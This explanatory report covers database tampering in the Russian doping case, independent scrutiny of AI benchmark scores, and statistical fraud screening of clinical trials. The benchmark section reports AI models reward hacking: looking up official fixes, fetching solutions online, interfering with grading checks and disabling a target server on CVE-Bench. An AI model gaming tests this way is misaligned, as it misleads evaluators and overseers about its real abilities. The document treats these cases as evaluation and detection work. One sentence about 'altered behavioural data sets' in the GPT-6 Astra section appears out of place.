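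The new and rewritten messages made it look as if Rodchenkov and a colleague, Timofey Sobolevsky, had faked positive results to extort money from athletes. The deleted messages incriminated another employee, Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who had become an important witness against Rodchenkov. In one, Kudryavtsev told a colleague what time of receipt should be written on a sample's custody record.

Message number 309 shows how much a forger had to change:

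| | Whistleblower's copy | 2019 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Kudryavtsev | Sobolevsky |
| Recipient | Sobolevsky | Rodchenkov |
| Sent on 2 July 2013 | 10:55 | 11:05 |
| Read | 10:55 | 15:38 |
| Content | "Tim, we will soon be giving it" | Suggests telling Kudryavtsev that they make samples look dirty and that athletes pay them bonuses |

The forger changed the message but left evidence of the change. The system numbered messages in the order staff sent them. In the whistleblower's copy, message 309 was sent at 10:55 and message 311 at 10:59, so message 310 must have been sent between those times. In the 2019 copy, however, message 309 has a time of 11:05. The experts also recovered a deleted log that contained the original text. The new text was too long for the space the old text had occupied, so the database stored it in two pieces, which the experts saw nowhere else. They used the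 order in which the system had written the data to date the changes to between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

WADA publicly confirmed in 2017 that the whistleblower's copy was authentic (SBS, *WADA confirms Moscow lab data*). Whoever altered the database could therefore expect WADA to find differences between the two copies, but could not change the one WADA already held. Investigators quoted by AP believed the planted messages were meant to blame those differences on Rodchenkov and his colleagues.

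In October 2019 Russia's sports ministry gave WADA a hard drive with more backups, supposedly from the system administrator's computer and a test server. These backups contained the same planted messages. The experts found that someone had altered the material only days before the ministry handed it over, and RUSADA didn't rely on it in court.

### The administrator's explanations

RUSADA accepted that the laboratory's system administrator, Mochalov, had carried out the operations on the LIMS, but maintained that they were routine. Mochalov said in a written statement that his predecessor had told him to set the clock to a random date in 2015 whenever the system became unstable. He said he had deleted the log entries to avoid confusing his own actions with system errors, and had deleted the files in January as part of ordinary maintenance. Russian experts added that he had deleted the 450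 backups to free up disk space.

Each of these explanations conflicted with other evidence. About 93 percent of the disk was already free. RUSADA itself had submitted a report in which the security company Kaspersky found no signs that the database servers were unstable in those two months. WADA's experts found no similar deletions at the start of earlier years.

The arbitrators thought that an administrator who had innocently done such extensive work would have recorded it and told WADA at once, because WADA and the Russian side had corresponded at length about preserving the evidence. They considered this objection sufficient on its own. They also gave Mochalov's statement little weight because WADA's lawyers couldn't question him. On the eve of the hearing they learned that he had severe pneumonia, but they received no medical evidence. The Russian experts had largely repeated what he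 told them.

### RUSADA's objections to the whistleblower's copy

RUSADA had a stronger argument about the whistleblower's copy. Almost nothing is known about who made it or how, and WADA withheld some of the underlying files to protect its source. Two former employees, Sobolevsky and Oleg Migachev, had logged in to the Moscow system from the United States more than 350 times by June 2016. According to RUSADA, Kaspersky found no trace of the copy on the laboratory's servers, and RUSADA concluded that it was created elsewhere. RUSADA also complained that WADA had spent ten months and over 6,000 hours on its analysis, while RUSADA had only a fraction of that time to respond.

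These points matter less because the arbitrators found enough evidence of manipulation on the Moscow disks without the whistleblower's copy. Once carved data had confirmed the three rewritten messages, they accepted the copy as evidence for the other 35 differences. RUSADA's own forensic expert could not explain how text from that copy got into the deleted space of the 2019 disks unless the text had once been in the system.

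The remote logins don't explain the changes to the messages either. The logins ended in June 2016, and the messages changed more than two years later, when the laboratory was under the Investigative Committee's control. Kaspersky's finding that the copied file was absent doesn't show that its contents were never in the database, and overwriting the free space could have erased traces of the file.

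RUSADA's director general at the time publicly acknowledged that the changes had been proved, a view that differed from RUSADA's later position. In a letter of September 2019, he asked why anyone would change the database "to protect fallen athletes".

### Why the court halved the sanction

RUSADA never controlled the laboratory's data, and neither WADA nor the arbitrators accused it of altering them. RUSADA argued that it was being punished for failing to do something it couldn't do. The arbitrators replied that an organisation can validly promise a result that depends on others. They reasoned that if a national agency could escape responsibility by blaming its government, governments could interfere without consequences. They attributed the alterations to "the Russian authorities" but didn't identify who had ordered them.

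WADA asked for four years of restrictions, including bans on displaying Russia's flag at major events and on Russia hosting them. The Court of Arbitration for Sport imposed two years. It considered four years legally possible, but noted that the standard periods in the rules were shorter and that WADA had meant the restrictions to cover only one summer and one winter Olympics. It also weighed the restrictions as a whole and didn't want to penalise a new generation of athletes too heavily. WADA (2021) complained that the award did not fully explain the reduction. The two years, from December 2020 to December 2022, still included a summer and a winter Games because the pandemic had delayed the Tokyo Olympics.

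### Cases against athletes

Proving that someone altered the database is easier than proving that a particular athlete doped. In January 2024 a panel of the modern pentathlon federation acquitted Frolov for lack of evidence, and WADA appealed. The appeal arbitrators accepted the whistleblower's copy as authentic and reliable, but said it might not be enough on its own to prove a violation.

They therefore considered it together with McLaren's emails. Four days after Frolov gave his sample, Sobolevsky emailed its number and the names of the three steroids. The reply contained Frolov's name and the word "SAVE", which fits the method McLaren had described.

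The scheme depended on accurate first tests, because officials had to know which samples to hide. This weakens Frolov's argument that a laboratory this dishonest could not be trusted to have measured anything correctly. One expert witness said, "you can be a cheater, but still be a good scientist". Frolov also suggested that a teammate's sample had contaminated his, but this is unlikely because his contained 16 nanograms of oxandrolone per millilitre and the teammate's only 2.6.

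By April 2026, cases based on the Moscow data and samples had led to 302 sanctions against 291 Russian athletes in 22 sports, with four more cases pending, according to The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). Weightlifting accounted for 107 of them and athletics for 93.

### What WADA could not recover

In 2019 WADA's investigators warned that the tampering had seriously damaged up to 145 of their 298 priority cases, Inside the Games reported. A source close to WADA thought some of these could be saved. The later number of sanctions suggests that many cases survived, although the sanctions and the priority cases may not involve the same athletes. The arbitrators concluded that, because of the deletions, nobody will ever know how many athletes and officials escaped detection.

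Russia also sent WADA 2,262 stored urine samples in April 2019, but retesting them can't fill all the gaps, because the doping scheme included swapping athletes' urine for clean urine so that later tests would match the false reports. The whistleblower's copy can't fill them all either, because it begins in January 2012 and WADA had asked for data from 2011 onwards. Someone deleted the 2011 database, along with others, the day before the second team arrived.

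## Independent checks of AI benchmark claims

AI test results are often easier to check than results from stored urine, because anyone with access to a released model can rerun the test. Developers announce new models with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software bugs. They usually run these tests themselves, and a high score can help them win customers.

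A published score can mislead for four reasons. The developer may have invented it, measured it on a different model from the one it released, or given the model unusually favourable settings, such as far more computing time than customers get. The model may also have found the answers somewhere instead of solving the tasks, perhaps without the developer noticing.

| Reason the score misleads | Cases | Main evidence |
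|---|---|---|
| Different model | Llama 4 on LMArena | The released version ranked far lower |
| Favourable settings | o3 on FrontierMath, GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Published scores under more than one setting |
| Answers found or supplied | IQuest-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, several entries on Terminal-Bench | Transcripts and the submitted software |

The critics in these disputes did not show that anyone had invented a number. A rerun could expose an invented score if the gap were large enough, and it can also expose a switch of models or settings. A rerun is less useful when the model has found the answers in a faulty test environment, because a second run there may produce the same inflated score. A checker then needs the transcripts, which record everything the model was given and everything it produced.

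### The version of Llama 4 that people voted on

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, Meta cited a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but Meta noted that it belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version Meta released.

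According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena responded to complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, it fell from second place to fifth. The released version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have disclosed more clearly that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters.

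The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models have similar scores. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by 35 points wins only about 55 percent of their comparisons. But the two ranks are good evidence that the advertised score did not apply to the model people could download.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed reports of uneven quality to outside services that had not yet set up the models properly. Neither statement explains the LMArena result, since the site has no answer key to train on and Meta had acknowledged using a separate version of the model there.

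In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which fits what happened on LMArena. However, LeCun had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have known the details first-hand. He was also leaving Meta after disagreements about the company's direction.

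Independent evaluators can also have trouble establishing which model they tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that refused some questions or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56 percent, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Both scores are accurate, but only the second measures Fable 5 alone. In one product that evaluators used, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, so someone who read just the answers would have missed it.

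### OpenAI's two scores for o3

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25 percent of them, when no other available model had solved more than about 2 percent. In Epoch AI's own test in April 2025, the released model solved about 10 percent.

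OpenAI had disclosed part of the reason in December. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said then that o3 had reached the higher score "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had used a great deal of computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reposted news report, notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

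Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a more capable harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its memory. It may also have used a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the test had 180 and Epoch's had 290.

The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set of 290 contained all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and failed every new problem would still score 15.5 percent. At a score of 10 percent on 290 problems, the standard error is just under 2 percentage points, so chance would not normally produce a 5.5-point difference.

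ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, tested both the preview and the released version of OpenAI's o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the preview scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at its low computing setting and the released version scored 41 percent. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture.

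The o3 result can still reasonably be classed as a case of favourable settings. OpenAI's lower December score came before the release, so the preview itself seems to have scored about 10 percent under ordinary conditions. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, wrote that Epoch didn't know what the higher scores meant, but was fairly sure the public couldn't get that level of performance from the model. Customers therefore couldn't reproduce the headline score, but this is not evidence that OpenAI made it up.

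OpenAI's role in creating the test caused a separate controversy. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except those for a 50-problem set that Epoch was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

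If OpenAI had trained the released model on the solutions, the model should have scored much higher than 10 percent. The score is therefore some evidence against such training, though it is weaker evidence about the preview. Testing models on problems whose solutions no developer has seen would be a more direct check.

### Figures that changed when GPT-6 Astra came out

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page and found that several scores had changed within hours. Some changed again later. The last column below comes from a later copy of the page (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

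| Score | First copy | Changed to | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench tasks | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
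| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Sol is Astra's predecessor, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic makes the Claude models. The temporary changes on FrontierMath made Astra look stronger by comparison, but the changes on HealthBench and ExploitBench narrowed its lead. Five of the eight figures went back to their original values. Of the three lasting changes, two raised a competitor's score and one raised Astra's by 0.2 points. In the altered behavioural data sets, by contrast, the changes consistently supported the hypothesis.

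OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of what the available models could do, and that most scores vary by a few percentage points between runs. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because developers are still adjusting the model and the tests. Fable's fall of almost ten points on FrontierMath was a difference of only four problems, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 41 private problems.

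The hallucination rate is harder to assess. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't even give the number of test items. A rate of 4.2 percent has a standard error of about 2 points if the test has 100 items, so a drop to 2 percent could easily be noise. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and the drop would need another explanation. Reuel and Hardy also pointed out that a developer can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to improve its score, which resembles how some drug laboratories tested into compliance.

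OpenAI's two explanations for Sol's ExploitBench scores are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it might restore the 5.5 percent score because the 11.5 percent score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. In a footnote on the later page, OpenAI attributed the lower score to a step limit that it said real customers would not face.

### Two ways to play the same games

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 caused the biggest dispute. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. An embargoed draft of the launch page listed 98.6 percent, and the published page listed 99.9. Both figures appear in the benchmark maker's own tests, described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

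| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI therefore probably replaced the result for maximum effort with the slightly better one for high effort. According to the launch page, each score is the best achieved at any effort level. Choosing the best of six noisy results inflates a score a little, but here the six were within about three points of one another.

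The harness made a much bigger difference. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, so the model could build on earlier work. With these features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort without them.

Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness was unfair to its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move and eventually could no longer see its earliest moves. Enabling the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, so it considers scores obtained with them a better guide to real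 use.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare all models under the same conditions, and thinks a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games with it. It accepts that testing with the other harness answers a legitimate question and now publishes both results. It also said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence.

ARC Prize's own tests confirm Astra's score of 99.9 percent. However, OpenAI's launch table is misleading because it puts this score next to 7.8 percent for Sol, which used the standard harness. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Astra used different settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the fair comparison, with both models on the standard harness, as 62.7 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for Sol, and admits that TNW had repeated the misleading one. Astra's improvement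 is still very large in the fair comparison.

### Transcripts of copied answers

SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 bugs in real software. IQuestLab announced that its coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, had scored 81.4 percent, and published the transcripts. Readers found that in some runs the model had looked up the official fix. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used an outdated test environment that still contained later versions of the software. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2 percent.

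The correction lowered the number of solved problems from 407 to 381 out of 500. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, and the model may also have looked up answers to problems it could have solved anyway. IQuestLab published the transcripts that contained the evidence against its score, which makes an oversight more likely than deliberate deception. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that outsiders could use the transcripts stored with the SWE-bench leaderboard to check how the same flaw affected other entries. Epoch AI removes the later versions and blocks internet access when it runs the benchmark, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

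The 2026 DebugML audit reported cheating in at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks. The rate of cheating can't be calculated from that count without knowing how many submissions the auditors examined. The developers may not have intended to cheat, since a model can cheat without its developer's knowledge.

The team behind Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, makes this distinction in its own notice about cheating. Terminal-Bench uses "reward hacking" for a model that exploits a loophole, and "cheating" for a submitter who changes the test or gives the agent information about particular tasks. It describes these cases:

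| Entry | What the team found | Submitter's response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1 | Encrypted solutions stored in the agent's software | Public apology | Removed |
| Pilot | The tests for each task supplied to the agent | Said it was an accident | Removed, invited to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | The agent fetched solutions from the internet in several runs | None mentioned | Those runs rescored to zero |

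OB-1 is the closest of these to deliberate falsification. A misconfigured script could copy a folder of tests by accident, but encrypting solutions and building them into the software is much harder to explain as an accident. OB-1's developer had also changed the time limits in an earlier entry, and said it hadn't known this was against the rules. The Terminal-Bench team now requires transcripts for every successful run and uses an AI model to search them for reward hacking. Submitters can challenge the model's conclusions.

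Models have also cheated on tests run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that has no product to promote. CAISI used an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past tests. Hamin and Edelman report that on Cybench, a set of security challenges, models succeeded by looking up the answers in at least 0.3 percent of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, they did so in at least 0.1 percent of runs, and in another 0.2 percent they passed by interfering with the checks that graded their work. The rate was highest, at least 4.8 percent, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models disabled the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

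Cheating rates below 1 percent would hardly affect a score, but a rate of 4.8 percent could change which of two closely matched models scored higher, especially if only one of them cheated. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. They come from tests run by a government evaluator, so they don't show how often cheating affects the scores that developers publish.

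### How often reported scores hold up

Notorious cases are a poor guide to how accurate developers' scores usually are, because scores that independent tests confirm rarely make the news. Epoch AI compared scores more systematically on GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model it had tested and compared its own result with the published score.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error |
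|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

To test each pair, Epoch divided the difference by its own standard error:

z = (published score − Epoch's score) / standard error

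A z above about 2 in magnitude would be significant at the 5 percent level, but none of the eight exceeded 1, and the smallest p-value was 0.32. Even Llama 4 Maverick's published score was close to Epoch's, so whatever LeCun meant by "fudged" doesn't seem to have affected this benchmark much. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

The comparison is better at ruling out large exaggerations than small ones. With a standard error of 2.7 points, it flags a published score only if the score is more than 5 points too high. Pooling the models makes small exaggerations slightly easier to detect. Excluding Mistral's figure, which came from a third party, the seven developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. Chance would produce an average gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so there is no good evidence of a general bias, though a small one is possible.

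GPQA Diamond is an easy benchmark to reproduce. It has 198 multiple-choice questions, and when Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on one model, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, which was within the normal variation. Scores on tests in which a model acts as an agent depend much more on the harness, the software that runs the model. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness altered GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent. Close agreement between published and rerun scores on GPQA Diamond therefore doesn't mean that agent benchmarks will agree as well. A rerun also can't show whether a model saw the questions during training, because that would raise both the published score and the rerun score.

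Independent scores can also be wrong. Shortly after Llama 4 came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that it had been rejecting correct answers because of how the models phrased them. Fixing this raised the overall score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, from 36 to 43. Epoch AI corrected or removed FrontierMath problems in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42 percent of them. Every model's score rose, but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

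## False alarms and missed fabrications in screening

Statistical checks sometimes flag honest data and sometimes miss fabricated data. A stricter threshold for flagging data reduces false alarms but increases missed fabrications. The probability that flagged data is fabricated depends on how often the check makes each kind of error and how common fabrication is in the data being screened.

### Why most flags can be wrong

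The standard measures epidemiologists use for the accuracy of medical tests also work for fraud checks. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated submissions that the check flags. Specificity is the share of honest submissions that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged submissions that are fabricated.

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 submissions, 2 percent of them fabricated, and screens them with a check that has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. On average, the results would be:

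| | Fabricated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 16/65, or about 25 percent. Three flags in four are false alarms, even though the check classifies 947 of the 1,000 submissions correctly. There are 49 times as many honest submissions as fabricated ones, so a small error rate among them outweighs a high detection rate among the others. In general,

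positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The screen is still worth running, because 65 submissions picked at random would include only one or two fabrications. But Mo and colleagues warn that flagging a sound trial can delay legitimate evidence, use up reviewers' time and damage reputations.

The same check can look excellent when fraud is common. Willard-Grace, Klima and colleagues (2026), in *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods*, studied an online survey of parents that offered a $30 gift card and attracted bots posing as respondents. The researchers judged 905 of the 1,551 completed records to be fraudulent. One commercial fraud score flagged 609 of these and 27 valid records, so 96 percent of its flags were correct. If only 2 percent of records had been fraudulent, the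 same sensitivity (67 percent) and specificity (96 percent) would have made only about 25 percent of flags correct. These accuracy figures may be too high, since the researchers used warning signs of this kind to decide which records were fraudulent.

Nobody knows the base rate of fabrication for most kinds of submission. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that about 2 percent of FDA's 644 inspections of trial sites in fiscal year 2013 led to the most severe rating. That rating also covers violations such as failing to report side effects, and inspectors can miss fabrication, so the actual rate of fabrication could be lower or higher.

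### A second check has to be independent

If the regulator puts the 65 flagged submissions through a second, independent check of the same quality, it will flag on average 12.8 of the 16 fabricated ones and 2.45 of the 49 honest ones. The share of correct flags rises to

12.8 / (12.8 + 2.45) = 84 percent

In return, about seven of the 20 fabrications now escape instead of four.

Independence here means that an honest submission that fails the first check is no more likely than any other honest submission to fail the second, and likewise for fabricated ones. A pair of digit tests run on the same data doesn't meet this condition. Suppose one tests whether all ten last digits are equally common and the other counts readings that end in 0 or 5. If nurses at an honest clinic round blood pressures to the nearest 5, their data will fail both tests for the same reason. If the second test flagged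 80 percent of the 49 honest submissions and 90 percent of the 16 fabricated ones that failed the first, only 27 percent of the submissions flagged twice would be fabricated, compared with 25 percent of those flagged by the first test. Looking for the original instrument files would be a better second check, because rounding doesn't affect whether those files exist.

The same problem affects Carlisle's method, because baseline variables such as sex and height are correlated. Carlisle raised it himself, but Senn (2017), in *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, thinks he underestimated it.

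Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, make a similar objection to an analysis of 33 trials from one research group. The analysts had dismissed correlations between variables such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure as unimportant if they were consistent across trials. Their conclusion was right, since the group's lead researcher admitted fraud, but one correct result doesn't establish how often the test would flag an honest group.

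Klang and Olsson found extreme combined p-values in 34.6 percent of trials with more than seven baseline variables, compared with 18.9 percent of trials with seven or fewer. Correlations between variables could produce this difference, because they distort the combined result more when there are more variables. But the difference could also arise because additional variables make a genuine fault easier to detect.

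### Fabricated patients planted in a real trial

To measure a check's error rates, researchers need to know which data are fabricated. TransCelerate BioPharma, a drug-industry consortium, therefore planted fabrications in data from a trial in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The trial had 1,554 patients at 178 sites, and specialists in the disease invented data for 43 patients at seven of those sites. Analysts then searched vital signs, breathing tests, visit dates and side effects for unusual spreads, correlations, repeated values and digit preferences.

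TransCelerate divided up the data to imitate trials of different sizes, which gave four sets of results:

| Version | Sites flagged | Planted sites caught | Other sites flagged | Share of flags on planted sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 (25% of sites) | 6 of 7 | 39 | 13% |
| 1A | 28 (16%) | 5 of 7 | 23 | 18% |
| 2 | 19 (31%) | 5 of 7 | 14 | 26% |
| 2A | 11 (19%) | 3 of 7 | 8 | 27% |

Version 1 caught the most sites with planted data, but it also flagged about 23 percent of the sites without any. If 2 percent of sites had fabricated data, only about 7 percent of flags would be correct at those error rates. TransCelerate described the sensitivity and specificity as good in every version except 2A because both exceeded 70 percent.

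The task was harder than finding the fraudulent centre in the stroke trial, because the fabricated results covered an average of about six patients per site, while that centre had invented results for hundreds. Seven sites are too few to measure sensitivity precisely, and catching six of them is compatible with a true rate from about 42 percent to nearly 100 percent. Some of the 39 other flags may have pointed to real errors, or even real fabrication, that TransCelerate didn't know about. But the team devised its flagging rule after reviewing results from this trial, so the rule might do worse on a new one.

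### What Carlisle found in 5,087 published trials

Carlisle (2017), in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, applied his method to 5,087 trials that eight journals published between 2000 and 2015. Journals had already retracted 72 of them.

| Threshold for a flag | Retracted trials flagged | Unretracted trials flagged | Unretracted flags expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
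| Outermost 5 percent at either end | 31 of 72 (43%) | 763 of 5,015 (15.2%) | About 500 |
| Probability below 1 in 10,000 | 8 of 72 (11%) | 82 of 5,015 (1.6%) | About 1 at most |

If all retracted trials were fabricated and all others were genuine, about 4 percent of the flags at the looser threshold would be correct, and 9 percent at the stricter one. Retraction is a poor proxy for fabrication, though, because some of the 82 unretracted trials may be undiscovered frauds, and journals also retract trials for reasons such as inadequate ethical approval, even though the data may be genuine. Journals had also retracted some of the trials because a similar test had flagged them, which makes the method look more sensitive than it is. Seven of the eight retracted trials below the stricter threshold were by one anaesthetist, Yoshitaka Fujii.

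Chance can explain hardly any of the 82 flags. For 43 of those trials the probability was below 1 in 10¹⁵, and Carlisle concluded that the published baseline data could not be correct. He listed fraud as one possible cause of the wider excess of extreme results, along with unintentional errors, correlated variables, poor methods and stratified allocation. Stratified allocation, in which researchers randomise patients separately within categories such as age bands or hospitals, makes the groups more alike than simple randomisation would.

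Comparing the journals suggests that extreme results often had innocent causes. The six anaesthetic journals had retracted about one trial in 55 and the two general medical journals one in 242, yet the distributions of baseline data did not differ significantly between the two types of journal. If fraud had caused most of the extreme results, one would expect more of them in the anaesthetic journals, unless the general journals were worse at detecting it.

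Looking for repeated anomalies by the same author works somewhat better but still produces many uncertain cases. Carlisle searched for authors who had at least two trials with a probability below 1 in 100. He found three, including Fujii, who already had retracted trials, and 21 others who were the first or corresponding authors of 65 unretracted trials.

### When reviewers know which trials failed

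Baseline tests can't detect someone who randomises patients properly and then alters the results. Hujoel and Hujoel (2026), in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials*, therefore looked at outcomes. They divide the standard deviation by the average for each group at the end of the trial, and flag the trial if the difference in this ratio between the groups is both statistically significant and unusually large for trials of that kind. For HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, "unusually large" meant that the treatment group's ratio was less than about 58 percent or more than about 160 percent of the control group's.

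The method flagged 19 of 226 diabetes trials. Hujoel and Hujoel then applied seven further checks to the flagged trials and found at least one additional concern in 18 of them. This gives only limited support for the method, because they knew that these trials had failed the screen and did not report the full set of checks for the other 207. They did compare baseline data between the two groups, and found implausible tables more often among the flagged trials.

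The most common concern, found in 13 trials, was a "questionable statistical test". This included failing to name the test or using an ordinary one that doesn't allow for very unequal variances. The trials were flagged because their variances were unequal, so this concern is hardly separate evidence. Other concerns, such as calculation or data errors in three trials, were more informative.

A comparison group matters because careful readers find faults in many trials. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* describes an earlier study in which three scientists read 50 retracted and 50 unretracted trials without knowing which were which. They found mathematical or factual discrepancies in 84 percent of the retracted trials and 48 percent of the unretracted ones.

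Hujoel and Hujoel also ran simulations, which suggest that chance could account for several of the 19 flags. The method wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of honest trials with 250 patients per group, but about 8 percent of those with 20 per group. At the higher rate, 226 trials would produce about 18 false alarms. Most of the trials were larger than that, so the actual number is probably well below 18, although the flagged trials tended to be small.

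Dropout can cause false alarms too. When the fifth of the control group with the worst results left the study, the method flagged 11 percent of large honest trials and 17 percent of small ones. In one real case, the published paper didn't report standard deviations. The investigators later gave them to a review team, and either group could have made an error.

To measure sensitivity, Hujoel and Hujoel simulated a crude fraud that replaces the worst results in the treatment group with copies of the best one:

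| Share of treatment group replaced | Flagged, 20 per group | Flagged, 250 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.0% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 89.8% | 34.6% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 85.4% |

The method misses most trials in which half the treatment group are copies of a single patient. The copied values are at the low end and the rest lie well above them, so the overall scatter can look normal. The 125 identical results would be obvious in the spreadsheet, which is another reason for journals to ask for patient data.

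### Does an anomaly justify any conclusion about fraud?

Researchers disagree about how much they can conclude about fraud from a statistical anomaly, or from the lack of one. A dispute over spine-surgery journals involves both questions.

After other researchers raised suspicions about a group of back-pain trials, Levayer, Chew and colleagues (*Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, 2023) applied Carlisle's approach to categories such as sex and smoking status in 167 trials from four spine journals. The results were close to what chance predicts, except that five trials had extremely similar groups, when fewer than two such trials would be expected.

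Levayer and colleagues found possible explanations for three of the five trials. One had randomised patients separately in different countries, and another had only 15 patients per group, too few for the test they had used. The third came from the research group already under suspicion. Without these three, the excess was no longer significant. They concluded that there was no evidence of systemic fraud and that readers could generally assume these journals' trials were genuine, while remaining cautious. They would infer misconduct from an anomaly only when no other explanation exists.

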